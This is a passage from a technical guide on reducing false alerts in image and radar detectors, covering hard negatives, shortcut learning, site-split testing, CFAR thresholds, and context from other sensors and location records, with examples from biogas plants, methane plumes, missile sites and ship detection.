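Many detectors score each category separately and can also report nothing. This helps, but they learn what to ignore from the backgrounds in their training pictures, so an object unlike any of those backgrounds may score low or high. The biogas detector had labels for a whole plant, a digestion tank and a pile of biomass, but none for an oil tank, so it could only label an oil tank as a digestion tank or leave it unreported. De Senneville and colleagues list oil depots, farms and industrial zones among the places easily confused with biogas plants.

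Checking for parts reduced these errors. Every plant in the training data had at least one tank, and three was the most common number. For each possible plant, the program uses the scores of the tanks and piles inside the box to work out how likely each count is. It weights each likelihood by how typical that count is of real plants, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the original score. This moves a farm without tanks down the list. An oil depot is harder to exclude because the program may already have misclassified its tanks as digestion tanks.

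### Training with look-alikes

The usual remedy for look-alikes and missing categories is to add them to the training pictures, since randomly chosen backgrounds contain few of them. De Senneville and colleagues first trained a detector on 163 pictures with biogas plants and 163 without, then ran it over large areas of France. People checked its most confident detections, and the team added the false ones to the training set as pictures without biogas plants. The team then retrained the detector and repeated the process, eventually adding 200 of these hard negatives.

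Starting with the most confident mistakes makes good use of reviewers' time, but reviewers' own errors matter more here than usual, because rejecting a real plant will teach the detector to ignore similar plants in the next round of training. *Sequential Hard Mining* (2025), which detects dividing cells in tissue images, makes every example the program got wrong, including missed targets, more likely to appear in the next round. Repeating the missed targets guards against a bias towards false alerts.

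*Breakout-picker* (2026) uses images made with sound to find breakouts, places where rock has broken away from the wall of a borehole. Adding similar-looking structures as hard negatives mainly reduced false detections and did not greatly change how it marked real breakouts, an encouraging result for recall. It still produced false detections, which its developers attributed to taking all the hard negatives from one dataset.

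The plume detector shows a larger drawback. Bue and colleagues trained their networks on more than 13 plume-free tiles for every tile with a plume, many of them from places with high false readings. They compared three networks. One learned only whether each tile contained a plume, another learned to label every pixel, and the third did both, with an extra penalty for marking any pixel in a plume-free tile.

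| What the network learned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a tile contains a plume | 64% | 71% |
| Which pixels belong to a plume | 18% | 77% |
| Both | 49% | 66% |

Adding the tile-level penalty to the pixel network sharply reduced its false alerts but lowered its recall by 11 percentage points. Part of these changes may be due to the thresholds, which the team set separately for each network. The tile network did better than the combined one on both measures, though it outlined plumes much less accurately.

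Some of the missed plumes lay next to the kinds of roofs or processing errors that the networks had learned to reject. Bue and colleagues think this probably caused the misses, but they did not measure it. In a related test, a network missed 33% of plumes from power stations, all of them in cities full of misleading surfaces. Only 1.3% of the plumes came from power stations, so a lack of examples could explain the result just as well.

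Another approach is to give look-alikes their own label. Juarez, Salsavilca and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Cross-Domain SAR Oil Spill Segmentation via Morphological Region Perturbation*, used 1,112 Mediterranean radar images with separate labels for oil, look-alikes, sea, ships and land. A program trained this way has to learn how algae or calm water differ from oil, instead of treating everything except oil as a single background class. Reviewers can also check the patches it labelled as look-alikes for missed oil.

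If a program takes pictures as instructions, users can show it which look-alikes to ignore without retraining it. With *T-Rex-Omni* (2025), the user supplies example images of the target and its look-alikes. The program lowers each region's score according to its similarity to the closest look-alike example. A real target that resembles one of those examples also loses some of its score.

### Why new terrain brings new look-alikes

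Hard negatives from one region cover only the look-alikes found there. When Juarez and colleagues applied programs trained on Mediterranean images to images of the Peruvian coast, average overlap with the human-drawn areas fell from 67.8% to 51.8%. The programs often mistook Peruvian look-alikes for oil and failed to recognise slicks with unfamiliar shapes. The sea there is rougher, and the cold Humboldt Current changes the background and the shape of the slicks. Some of the drop may also come from less certain labels, since the team selected pictures taken up to 20 days after a reported spill.

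Peru had few labelled pictures, so the team made artificial ones. They moved, rotated and reshaped the outlines of real slicks and look-alikes, and a second program filled the new outlines with realistic radar texture. This raised average overlap by up to 6 points, with larger gains for oil (10.8 points) and look-alikes (14.6). Overlap reflects both false detections and misses, so these figures do not show how much recall changed.

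Bue and colleagues saw the same effect on land. A network trained only on their 2018 California survey had an F1 score (a single number combining precision and recall) of 0.73 on other tiles from that survey and 0.52 on tiles from Texas. Training on surveys from both states raised the Texas score to 0.73, but the combined network's precision fell substantially in Pennsylvania. Dark, dense forest there had produced false methane across most of the area of many images. The drier landscapes of California and Texas had not included this kind of background.

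The experts who labelled the Pennsylvania pictures also had trouble with them. In many, they could not pick out the plumes using the methane map alone, so they first looked for coal-mining equipment in detailed aerial pictures and then searched the map around it.

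## Testing for reliance on backgrounds and for failure in new places

A detector may report a truck in an empty car park, even when nothing there looks like a truck, because it is responding to the car park itself. Most trucks in its training pictures stood in car parks. A feature like this, which accompanied the right answer in training but is not part of the object being sought, is called a shortcut.

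### Why training produces shortcuts

Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether it belongs to the animal or the ground behind it. If nearly every wolf in the training photographs stands in snow, a white area at the bottom of the picture predicts "wolf" about as well as the shape of the muzzle and is easier to learn. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes networks' tendency to learn the easier features when these are enough to get the labels right. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of this one problem.

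In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by their backgrounds. In the 20 training photographs they chose, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

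The boxes in a detector's training pictures should weaken such links but do not remove them, because each box includes some background.

### The tank story

Lecturers and textbooks often illustrate shortcuts with a story about the US Army. Researchers train a neural network to find tanks among trees, and it correctly sorts photographs they had held back from training. On a new set of photographs, it does no better than chance. Someone notices that the network had only learned to recognise the weather, because all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the pictures without tanks on sunny days.

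The events in the tank story probably never happened. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions spanning several decades and could not trace any of them to an original report. The versions differ on whether the tanks were photographed in sun or cloud, whether they were American, Soviet or made of plywood, and whether the project took place in the 1960s or during the Gulf War. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published a full version in 1992 and called it a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus left that word out of a book the same year. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman concluded that a widely used set of tank images could not be the origin, because the story was already in print.

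The story may have started with a question from Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist. He recalled in 2013 that, at a talk about half a century earlier on a system for recognising tanks in aerial photographs, he had suggested to the speaker that the network was only distinguishing a bright picture from a dim one. Branwen found no sign that anyone confirmed this, and thinks that retellings turned the question into a result. Laveen Kanal and a colleague developed such a system for the US Army in the early 1960s. Kanal remembered the method as working well, but the Army classified the final reports. A 1962 report that he co-wrote describes a processing step that removes overall brightness, which would have made it unlikely that the system relied on brightness to detect tanks.

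Image classifiers do sometimes learn shortcuts. Branwen cites a 2019 comparison in which an older type of classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark on the photographs. The husky experiment is also becoming a legend, because a 2017 article retold it as an accident when it had been set up deliberately.

### Hiding the object

Five tests can help to find a shortcut, though each can also give a misleading result.

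| Test | Result that suggests a shortcut | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the object and keep the background | The alert remains, or accuracy stays well above guessing | The cover shows the object's outline |
| Paste the object onto another background | The answer changes to fit the new background | Pasting left visible traces, or the object is harder to see |
| Test on whole sites left out of training | Accuracy is much lower than with a random split | The new sites look different or are harder |
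| Compare groups of images | Errors are concentrated where object and background do not go together as usual | The group has too few images |
| Inspect heat maps | The maps highlight the background in many pictures | The map does not reflect how the model reached its answer |

Hiding the object is often the simplest test for reliance on backgrounds. If a detector still reports a truck after someone has edited the truck out of the picture, something else in the picture is causing the alert.

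In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks could classify photographs from their backgrounds alone. They sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, into nine groups, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, with 450 test photographs in each. They then covered each object with a patch of background from the same photograph. Five networks trained on whole photographs from these groups chose the right group 42% to 46% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Five others, trained on all of ImageNet, were right only 12% to 21% of the time. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. In a preliminary check, neither ImageNet's larger number of photographs nor its finer categories seemed to account for it.

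Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, used software to replace the object in each picture with realistic background, and had people supervise the results. On 1,137 such pictures, six classifiers choosing from 1,000 categories named the missing object 13% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Many of their wrong answers were also close to the right one, so the background was evidently narrowing down the choice.

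A tester can question a vision-language model without showing it the picture, as *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) does. If the model still answers correctly, the wording of the question may have revealed the answer. For example, "What colour is the truck by the gate?" implies that there is a truck.

### Changing the background

Xiao and colleagues also cut objects out of their photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. ResNet-50, a widely used network that they had not trained, got 96% of the original photographs right. It got 82% right when the background came from another picture of the same group, such as a dog on another dog's lawn, and 76% when the background came from a random group. The drop from 82% to 76%, or 6 percentage points, is the best estimate of the effect of misleading backgrounds, because both sets of pictures were cut and pasted in the same way.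 Across the ten networks, this drop ranged from 6 to 22 points.

They then searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network name the background's group instead of the object's. Because the search was designed to find failures, this figure is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary change of background would cause one.

Tests that paste objects onto new backgrounds need a control for the effects of pasting itself. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) compares two pictures only if the same object has the same size and position in both. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) pasted each object back onto its own background and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. Six of the 20 classifiers failed this check on the main set of photographs, so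 pasting alone can noticeably affect a classifier.

Li then tested the other 14 classifiers on eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background. Accuracy averaged 50.3% when the backgrounds were assigned to objects at random, and 43.7% with the hardest assignment, which Li had chosen using different classifiers and photographs. Most of the drop came from aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. In the earlier photographs, putting an aeroplane on a building instead of plain grey lowered accuracy by 51 points, while putting it on clouds lowered it by 4. An operator with little time should therefore test the combinations most likely to matter, such as a delivery truck in a barracks yard, instead of averaging over many random ones.

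*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out that a fall in accuracy does not prove that a classifier relies on the background. The classifier may be confusing two similar categories, or a grey aeroplane may be hard to see against a grey wall. A wrong answer that fits the new background, such as "boat" for a truck on the sea, is stronger evidence.

### Reliance on backgrounds in newer models

Bersch and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds that ranged from closely related to unrelated. They tested 35 classifiers, including CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions. All 35 were less accurate with the least related backgrounds than with the most related ones, by about 9 to 19 percentage points. A minority of backgrounds, more often man-made settings than natural ones, had the opposite effect. Xiao and colleagues used different pictures and much broader categories in 2020, so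 comparing the two studies cannot show whether reliance on backgrounds has decreased since then. Among the networks Xiao and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones tended to lose less accuracy when backgrounds were misleading.

Training can reduce a network's reliance on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues trained one network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds and another on the original pictures. The first was 17 percentage points more accurate on pictures with random backgrounds. It also did little better than guessing when the object was missing, which suggests that it made little use of the background. But it lost some accuracy on ordinary photographs, where the background is often a useful clue.

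Vision-language models have similar weaknesses. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues tested 15 of them on 124 pictures with misleading cues, such as ski poles carried by someone who is walking. The models answered 15% to 38% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Guessing would have scored 41%, and the models scored 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The test was especially hard because the researchers had chosen pictures that GPT-4o, one of the 15 models, got wrong.

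Telling GPT-4o to list possible misleading features before answering raised its score from 16% to 42% and lowered its score on ordinary questions by only two points. Further training produced a larger gain in a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its score rose from 35% to 78% on kinds of cue that were not in its extra training pictures, but its overall performance fell by 14%.

Models released since then may do better, but *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still treats reliance on backgrounds as an open problem and warns that it can persist when the object is absent. An operator testing a new model should therefore include images of the target's usual surroundings without the target.

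### Splitting the pictures by site

Developers usually hold back some pictures for testing. If they choose these at random, most sites will appear in both the training and the test pictures, and a program can do well just by recognising the site.

Suppose a company has 2,000 drone pictures, 200 from each of ten sites. Five sites are depots, where 190 of each 200 pictures show a truck, and five are building sites, where only 10 of each 200 do. One program recognises each site by its ground and fences, then answers "truck" for every depot picture and "no truck" for every building-site picture, without having learned anything about trucks. A second program recognises trucks wherever they are and is right 90% of the time.

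| | Random split | Split by site |
|---|---|---|
| Program that recognises the site | 95% | 50% on average |
| Program that recognises trucks | 90% | 90% |

The first program looks better when the pictures are split at random, but a split by site tests it on places that were not in its training pictures. If the ground and fences at those places are unrelated to whether a truck is present, it will classify 95% of pictures correctly at half of the new sites and 5% at the others. At a new building site that happens to resemble a depot, it would report a truck in all 200 pictures, and 190 of those alerts would be false.

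Ribeiro and colleagues found the same reversal with real data, though in text. They compared two programs that sorted writing about Christianity from writing about atheism. The first, which could use details such as message headers and authors' names, scored 94% on held-back posts from the same collection but 57% on web pages from elsewhere. The second, trained without many of those details, scored 89% on the posts and 69% on the web pages. Anyone choosing by the scores on the posts would have picked the program that did worse on the web pages.

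To split by site, a developer puts all pictures from one place in either the training set or the test set. What counts as a site depends on the task. For chest X-rays it is the hospital, since markers on the film can reveal which hospital took the picture. For wildlife it is the camera location, and for crops it is the farm, with field pictures kept apart from pictures of leaves on plain backgrounds. Frames from one drone flight also belong together, since neighbouring frames may be almost identical. If there are only a few sites, the developer can repeat the test, leaving a different site out of training each time.

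### Telling a shortcut from a change of setting

A model that doesn't rely on backgrounds can still score low at a new site, because the target itself may look different in another region or season, or through another camera. The target also looks smaller from a greater height.

For *WILDS*, a collection of tests for such changes, Koh and colleagues (2020) trained a detector to find wheat heads, the grain-bearing tops of the plants. They trained it on pictures from 18 photography sessions in Europe. The detector was 77% accurate on other pictures from the same sessions, but 51% accurate on pictures from sessions in Australia and North America. Accuracy here is the number of correct boxes divided by the total number of correct boxes, false boxes and misses.

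Some of the new fields were also harder, for instance because the wheat was more densely packed. To separate this difficulty from the effect of unfamiliarity, Koh and colleagues replaced some of the European training pictures with half the pictures from the new sessions, and tested both versions of the detector on the other half. Accuracy was 63% with the replacement and 50% without it. Lack of familiarity therefore explains at least 13 or 14 points of the original drop, and probably more, since most of the training pictures were still European. The benefit varied greatly between places, with a gain of 1 point at a Canadian site and 31 points in one session in Arizona.

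A classifier's average accuracy can hide a failure in one region. Koh and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 62 kinds of building and land use in satellite pictures from 2002 to 2013. On pictures from 2016 to 2018, it was right 32% of the time in Africa and 55% to 59% of the time in Asia, Europe, the Americas and Oceania. On pictures of new places taken during the training years, it was right 69% of the time in Africa, more often than in Asia, Europe or the Americas. A general difficulty in classifying African scenes therefore cannot explain the later gap.

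A shortage of training pictures does not fully explain the low accuracy in Africa either. Oceania had even fewer training pictures but the highest accuracy in the later pictures. Koh and colleagues suggest that buildings in Oceania may resemble those in regions with more data, while Africa may have changed more over the period. The African pictures also contained a different mix of categories, with many more single homes. When Koh and colleagues trained on the same number of pictures but took half from 2013 to 2018, accuracy in the worst region rose from 32% to 49%.

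*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) also found that models generally performed worst in Africa. *OT on the Map* (2026) divides the data into 25 countries or regions because places within one continent can differ so much. Someone looking for one kind of building needs to know the precision for that kind of building in the area they will search, and even a country's overall accuracy is too broad for this.

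Testers can also expose shortcuts by grouping pictures by both object and background, then comparing accuracy across the groups. Suppose 95% of the wolves in a test set stand on snow and 95% of the huskies stand on grass. A program that only recognises snow would be 95% accurate overall, but wrong about every wolf on grass and every husky on snow. Reporting accuracy separately for the four groups would reveal this. The unusual groups may need extra pictures, because a set of 100 huskies would include only five on snow, too few to give a reliable figure.

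To find out whether a shortcut or a change of setting is causing errors, an operator can first change the backgrounds in pictures from a familiar site. If accuracy falls by more than pasting alone would explain, a shortcut is likely. If accuracy holds there but is low at a new site, the new setting is the more likely cause. The operator can then test one change at a time by flying over the familiar site at the new height or with the new camera. If the setting is unfamiliar, the obvious remedy is to train on pictures from it. Correcting a shortcut requires training pictures that break the link between trucks and depots, such as pictures of trucks elsewhere and of depots without trucks. Both faults can occur together, so fixing one may not restore accuracy completely.

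### What heat maps can and cannot show

A heat map highlights the parts of a picture that seem to have affected a model's answer most. LIME, the method used by Ribeiro and colleagues, hides different patches of the picture, records how the answer changes, and fits a simple formula to estimate how much each patch matters.

The researchers tested whether heat maps help people notice a bad classifier. They showed 10 of the husky classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course. Eight answers were correct, but the classifier labelled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cause of its answers. After they saw heat maps for the same pictures, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the background.

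This is good evidence that heat maps can help with a simple, visible shortcut. But the students did not also judge a sound classifier, so the experiment cannot show how often heat maps would make people distrust a good one. Ribeiro and colleagues tested their method on classifiers whose important features were known, and it found more than 90% of those features. That test used book and film reviews, so it does not establish how accurate the maps are for images.

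Heat maps are less useful when a shortcut has no particular location. Overall brightness, blur and one camera's colour tint affect the whole picture, including the target, so a map might highlight a tank even if the network was responding to how dark the tank looked on a cloudy day.

A heat map can also show that a network has detected an object without showing that its final answer depended on that object. Bersch and colleagues studied a type of network that divides a picture into patches and then combines information from them. In some of its wrong answers, information from many individual patches still indicated the correct object, but the network had apparently failed to combine it properly. A map of those patches would look reassuring even though the answer was wrong. The study did not test heat maps, so it is only indirect evidence of how often they mislead.

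Testers can use a heat map more safely to choose what to change next. If it highlights the snow, they can replace the snow and see whether the answer changes. Branwen describes a 2017 demonstration of this kind on a photograph of a tank. Covering the tank's tracks affected the classifier's answer, but covering the sky made little difference.

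## Giving the system more context

An object's surroundings can help identify it, although they can also lead a detector to learn shortcuts. A bright dot on open water is probably a ship, but the same dot beside a reef may well be a rock. Developers can give a detector more of the scene as input, or leave it unchanged and adjust its alerts using earlier pictures, another sensor or records of where different objects occur. Each addition removes some false alerts but may also remove some real targets, so an operator needs to know how many of each it removes.

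### Thresholds that follow the background

A coastal radar receives echoes from waves as well as boats, and rough weather makes the wave echoes stronger. Suppose a fixed threshold lets through one wave echo in a million on a calm day. If the average wave echo then becomes five times stronger, the same threshold lets through about 63,000 in a million. (This assumes that the echoes vary like simple random noise, with their power following an exponential distribution.)

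Constant false alarm rate detection, or CFAR, avoids this by setting a separate threshold for each spot. The program averages the echoes in the cells around the one it is examining. It skips the cells right next to it, because a large ship may spill into them. It reports a target if the central cell exceeds the average by a set factor, which for simple noise is

factor = N × (P^(−1/N) − 1)

Here N is the number of surrounding cells and P is the false-alert rate the operator will accept. With 16 cells and a rate of one in a million, the factor is 21.9. If the true average were known, instead of estimated from 16 cells, the factor would be only 13.8. Using 32 cells lowers the factor to 17.3, but a larger neighbourhood is more likely to include a different kind of background.

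The false-alert rate stays constant, but recall falls when the sea is rough. If the average wave echo is 2 units on a calm day, the threshold is 44, and the radar detects a boat with an echo of 100. If the average is 10 on a rough day, the threshold is 219, and the radar misses the same boat.

CFAR also has trouble at boundaries. Next to a coast, strong echoes from land raise the average and can hide a boat. Some versions average the cells on each side separately, then use the higher average to reduce false alerts at boundaries or the lower one to help detect a ship when another is among the surrounding cells. Real waves produce more strong spikes than simple noise does, so the formula sets the threshold too low unless engineers model the sea more accurately.

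### Wider views and expected sizes

An image detector can also use the area around an object. Marcu (2016), in *A Local - Global Approach to Semantic Segmentation in Aerial Images*, built a network with two branches, one for the details of a small patch and one for the larger area around it, which the last layers combine. For example, a square shape that would probably be a building in a residential area is probably something else in the middle of a lake. The network outlined buildings in aerial pictures of Massachusetts more accurately than earlier programs did. The drawback is that relying on context could make a detector miss real structures in unlikely places, such as a houseboat on a lake.

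An operator who knows how much ground each pixel covers can use a simpler rule and discard anything too small or too large to be the target. Gao, Ram and Rodríguez (2020) tried this in *Object Sieving and Morphological Closing to Reduce False Detections*, using five older vehicle-finding programs on aerial videos of Tucson and Phoenix. They had already cropped the videos by hand to show only traffic lanes, which is itself useful context. Their filter discarded detections smaller than 5 pixels or larger than 160 (180 in Phoenix), then joined neighbouring fragments and filled small holes.

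False detections fell by 31% to 94%, depending on the program and the city. Correct detections also fell in nine of the ten tests, by 3% to 21%. In the test with the largest drop in false detections, they fell from 3,201 to 183, while correct detections fell from 3,515 to 3,007.

The recall figures leave out some of this loss. If one detection covered two cars, Gao and colleagues counted one car as correctly detected and did not count the other as a miss. In one Tucson test, the filtered results contained 3,126 correct detections and 82 misses, which account for only 3,208 of the 4,012 vehicles. The filter had probably merged the other 804 with their neighbours when it joined fragments. The team calculated recall as 97%, but only 78% of the vehicles had their own detection.

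### Looking for the parts of a site

A missile site contains objects that a random ring of tracks does not, such as launch pads and the vehicles that carry and fire the missiles. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) used these objects to improve the search of south-east China by Marcum and colleagues. A newer network that detects whole sites, trained on 101 sites elsewhere in China, reduced the list of candidates from about 2,100 to 354. These included all 16 known sites and 338 false detections.

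The team then ran separate detectors for launch pads, missiles, launch vehicles and groups of launch vehicles on images of the area around each candidate, with half-metre pixels. They counted the detections within 150 metres of the candidate's centre and tried several ways of turning the counts into a decision.

| Method | Real sites kept | False candidates left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-site network alone | 16 of 16 | 338 | 4.5% |
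| Small neural network using counts of all the parts | 16 of 16 | 39 | 29% |
| The same, counting overlapping detections separately | 15 of 16 | 11 | 58% |
| At least one launch pad, with or without equipment | 13 of 16 | 9 | 59% |

Checking only for launch pads removed nearly all the false candidates, so the other parts mainly helped recover real sites that the pad rule missed. None of these methods requires every part to be present. A rule that did would probably reject inactive sites, which may have pads but no missiles or vehicles. The simplest method the team tried for combining parts accepted a candidate if any one part passed its threshold.

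These results are somewhat optimistic because Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations and picked the best using the same 16 sites. Even without that selection, finding all 16 sites would be compatible with a true recall as low as 83%, at 95% confidence.

The parts can also be used to reorder the list without deleting anything. When the team added the scores for the parts to the score for the whole site, the average position of a real site in the list of 354 improved from 63rd to 16th. If all 16 real sites were at the top, the average would be 8.5. A reviewer who works down the list finds most real sites early and can still reach one with no visible parts.

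Training a detector to reject look-alikes, as is usually advised, can make it less useful for finding sites. The team retrained the missile detector with empty launch pads and other parts as hard negatives, so that it would respond to the missile itself. Candidate rankings that used the detector then got worse, with the average position slipping from 44th to 79th. The original detector had apparently used the pad under the missile as a clue, which helps in a search for missile sites but would be harmful when counting missiles.

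Most of the added work was labelling, since the training set included 3,910 empty launch pads and 2,733 launch vehicles. The part detectors added little computing because they ran only around the 354 candidates. They saved reviewers little time in this search. At the speed of the reviewers in the original study, checking 354 candidates takes about seven minutes and checking 55 takes about one. Over an area a hundred times larger, review time would fall from about twelve hours to about two.

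Expert knowledge about a site doesn't always help. In *Analysis of GEOBIA Algorithms for Contextual Detection of DPRK Missile Testing Facilities*, Plensdorf (2019) collected the visual cues that analysts mention when writing about North Korean facilities. Programs restricted to those cues were not necessarily more accurate than programs that used every available measurement. The comparison covered only two facilities, but it is a reason to test an expert's rule before relying on it.

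### Looking again later

A second picture of the same place can show whether an alert was a passing fault. Pearl, Warner and Lee (2026), in *Automating the Wildfire Detection and Scheduling Pipeline with Maneuverable Earth Observation Satellites*, simulated two satellites searching for fires over 14 days. The fire locations were real, but the infrared pictures came from simulation software. Each time the detector reported a fire at a place it had reported before, the system updated the probability of a fire there:

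new probability = s × old / (s × old + f × (1 − old))

Here s is the detector's score on the latest pass, and f is the assumed chance of an alert where there is no fire, which was about 0.31 for the main detector. A place counted as a confirmed fire when its probability of fire passed 95%.

If the detector scores the same place 0.73 each time, the probability rises from 73% after the first sighting to 86%, 94% and 97% after the next three, so four sightings are enough to put the place on the list. A score below 0.31 lowers the probability, so places with weak or erratic scores stay off the list.

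The method works less well for false alerts that recur. In daytime pictures, small islands appeared as bright spots on a dark sea. The detector scored one of them 0.73, while real fires in the validation pictures averaged about 0.72, so an island that keeps getting this score joins the list as quickly as a typical fire. The formula counts each pass as new evidence, but the island looks much the same every time. If the detector reports an island on every daytime pass, the true value of f there is close to 1, and another alert provides almost no evidence of fire.

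Pearl and colleagues also found false alerts on bright ground in dry regions at night. In their example, later passes removed all but the brightest of these alerts, but islands often reached the final list. With satellites that could change orbit, the list contained 160 detections, and 37 (23%) of them were false. Many of the correct ones were repeats, since there were only 81 fires. The paper does not give the number of false alerts before and after the later passes, so the share they removed is unknown.

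The errors also came late. With satellites in fixed orbits, all of the first 14 confirmed detections were real, but 11 of the 32 added in the last three and a half days were false. Recurring look-alikes would produce this pattern, because they need several passes to build up a high probability.

The other drawback was delay. Neither version confirmed any fires in the first three and a half days, although 36 had been active by then. More satellites would shorten the wait. A lower threshold would too, but it would produce more false alerts.

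Comparing pictures of the same place over time is a better way to deal with islands. According to Pearl and colleagues, FireSat, a constellation of 50 satellites planned by Google and several partners, compares each new picture with the previous 1,000. An island is bright in the earlier pictures too, so it shows no change. Radiologists similarly compare a patient's new mammogram with earlier ones. The method needs well-aligned earlier pictures, and it can miss a target that was already there, such as a truck that has not moved for a year.

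### Matching alerts with another sensor

Many ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). If a satellite radar detects an object where a ship was broadcasting, the object is almost certainly that ship. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) matched radar detections with AIS broadcasts in coastal waters around the world from 2017 to 2021.

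A ship rarely broadcasts at the exact moment the satellite passes, and at 10 knots it moves about 1.5 kilometres in five minutes. To match broadcasts with detections, a program therefore has to estimate where each ship was when the radar took its picture, then score how well each detection fits. To choose the score that counts as a match, the team estimated how many broadcasting ships should have appeared in the pictures. Their *Author Correction* (2024) shows that this estimate combined the likelihood that each ship was inside the picture with a factor for its length and the radar's spacing.

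A match with public tracking data is good evidence that an alert is correct, but a missing match is weak evidence that it is false, because many real vessels are not publicly tracked. Paolo and colleagues found that 72% to 76% of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking, as was 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessel activity. Suppose a radar detects 100 real fishing vessels, 25 of which are broadcasting, and also produces 10 false alerts. Deleting every unmatched alert would remove all 10 false alerts, along with the correct alerts for 75 real vessels.

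Vessels that do not broadcast may also be the ones inspectors most want to find. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* reports that only a handful of the few hundred vessels on a list of illegal fishing vessels broadcast AIS in 2020 and 2021. It also describes a review of about 200 vessels with reported forced labour, roughly a quarter of which broadcast. A fisheries agency should therefore use matches to set aside known ships and spend its time on the rest. A harbour that requires every vessel to broadcast could reasonably treat an unmatched alert with more suspicion.

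Maps remove a different group of false alerts. Rocks and uncertain coastlines look like ships on radar, so Paolo and colleagues did not classify objects within one kilometre of shore. They also left out much of the Arctic and Antarctic, where sea ice would have caused too many false alerts. Excluding the shoreline meant they missed small boats that stay close to land, though the radar misses most vessels under 15 metres anyway.

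Ignoring a narrower strip of water along the coast lets a ship-detection program find more boats, but it also lets through more false detections. The program in *A Synergic Integration of AIS Data and SAR Imagery to Monitor Fisheries* ignored only the first 250 metres from land, and it mistook a pier that extended beyond the strip and a ship's wake for vessels. A better map would prevent the first error, while the second requires a rule for detections very close to a known ship.

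Combining sensors on this scale involved two petabytes of imagery, or about two million gigabytes, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Mapping Human Activity at Sea From Space*. For buildings on land, a register of schools might serve the same purpose as a ship's broadcast. It would take far less storage, but it helps only if someone connects it to the targeting system.

### Using place and season

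Some animals look so alike that the place is a better clue than the picture. If an image classifier gives a probability for each species, and records show how common each species is at that place and time of year, the two can be combined:

p(class | image, place) ∝ p(class | image) × p(class | place) / p(class)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results for all classes have to be scaled to add up to 1. The last term, p(class), is the share of each class in the classifier's training pictures. Dividing by it avoids counting a class's frequency twice. If 1% of the animals in the training pictures are wolves, the classifier's output already reflects their rarity, and the rule should not lower their probability again for the same reason.

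Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of wolves and dogs scores a picture 0.7 for wolf and 0.3 for dog. At the camera's location, wolves make up 1% of the wolves and dogs.

| | Wolf | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the image | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Share of animals at this place | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Product, divided by the training share of 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.594 |
| Scaled to add up to 100% | 2.3% | 97.7% |

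The picture looked more like a wolf, but the final answer is "dog", which is usually right. Of 1,000 such pictures, only about 23 would show wolves.

If wolves have moved into the area since the records were last updated and now make up 30% of these animals, the correct probability for the picture is 50%, but the system still gives 2.3%. With the old records, it labels an animal a wolf only if the image score is above 0.99. If the records put the share of wolves at zero, as a strict range filter does outside a species' known range, the system will never identify a wolf, whatever the picture shows. The error can also sustain itself, because if the system suppresses every wolf alert in an area, the records there will continue to show no wolves.

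Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019), in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, used location and date to help identify 8,142 species in photographs from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers record wildlife. They trained a small network to estimate which species occur at a given longitude, latitude and day of the year. Adding these estimates to an image classifier raised its accuracy on one set of test photographs from 60.2% to 72.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from location, since accuracy was still 72.4% without the date. A stronger classifier improved almost as much, from 66.2% to 77.5%, so location supplied information that better image analysis did not.

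The rule barely improved accuracy on everyday objects, from 50.2% to 50.7%. iPods, for example, look the same everywhere, and people own them in many countries. An operator can therefore expect this method to help more when look-alikes are found in different places.

The volunteers' records show where people saw a species, but not where it was absent. Mac Aodha and colleagues trained their network to treat a species as absent wherever nobody had reported it, which they call "a very strong assumption". This lets the network reject wrong answers firmly, but it also makes the network treat unvisited places as empty. Most of the photographers were in North America, Europe and New Zealand. The test photographs came from the same website and probably had the same bias, so the results may not carry over to a survey in a remote forest.

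The team tried to allow for this by modelling the photographers as well. If someone who often photographs toads visits a pond and reports none, that is weak evidence that there are no toads. The idea is sensible, but it made almost no difference to accuracy.

A simpler protection is to keep every probability above some minimum. Mac Aodha and colleagues found that simpler methods, which looked up the nearest recorded sightings, became more accurate when they gave every species a small starting share. In the wolf example, mixing 90% of the local records with 10% of an even split raises the wolf's local share to 5.9% and the final probability to 13%. This is still below one half, but it may be high enough to send the picture to a person. The minimum also causes more false wolf alerts in places without wolves.

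### A second check by a vision-language model

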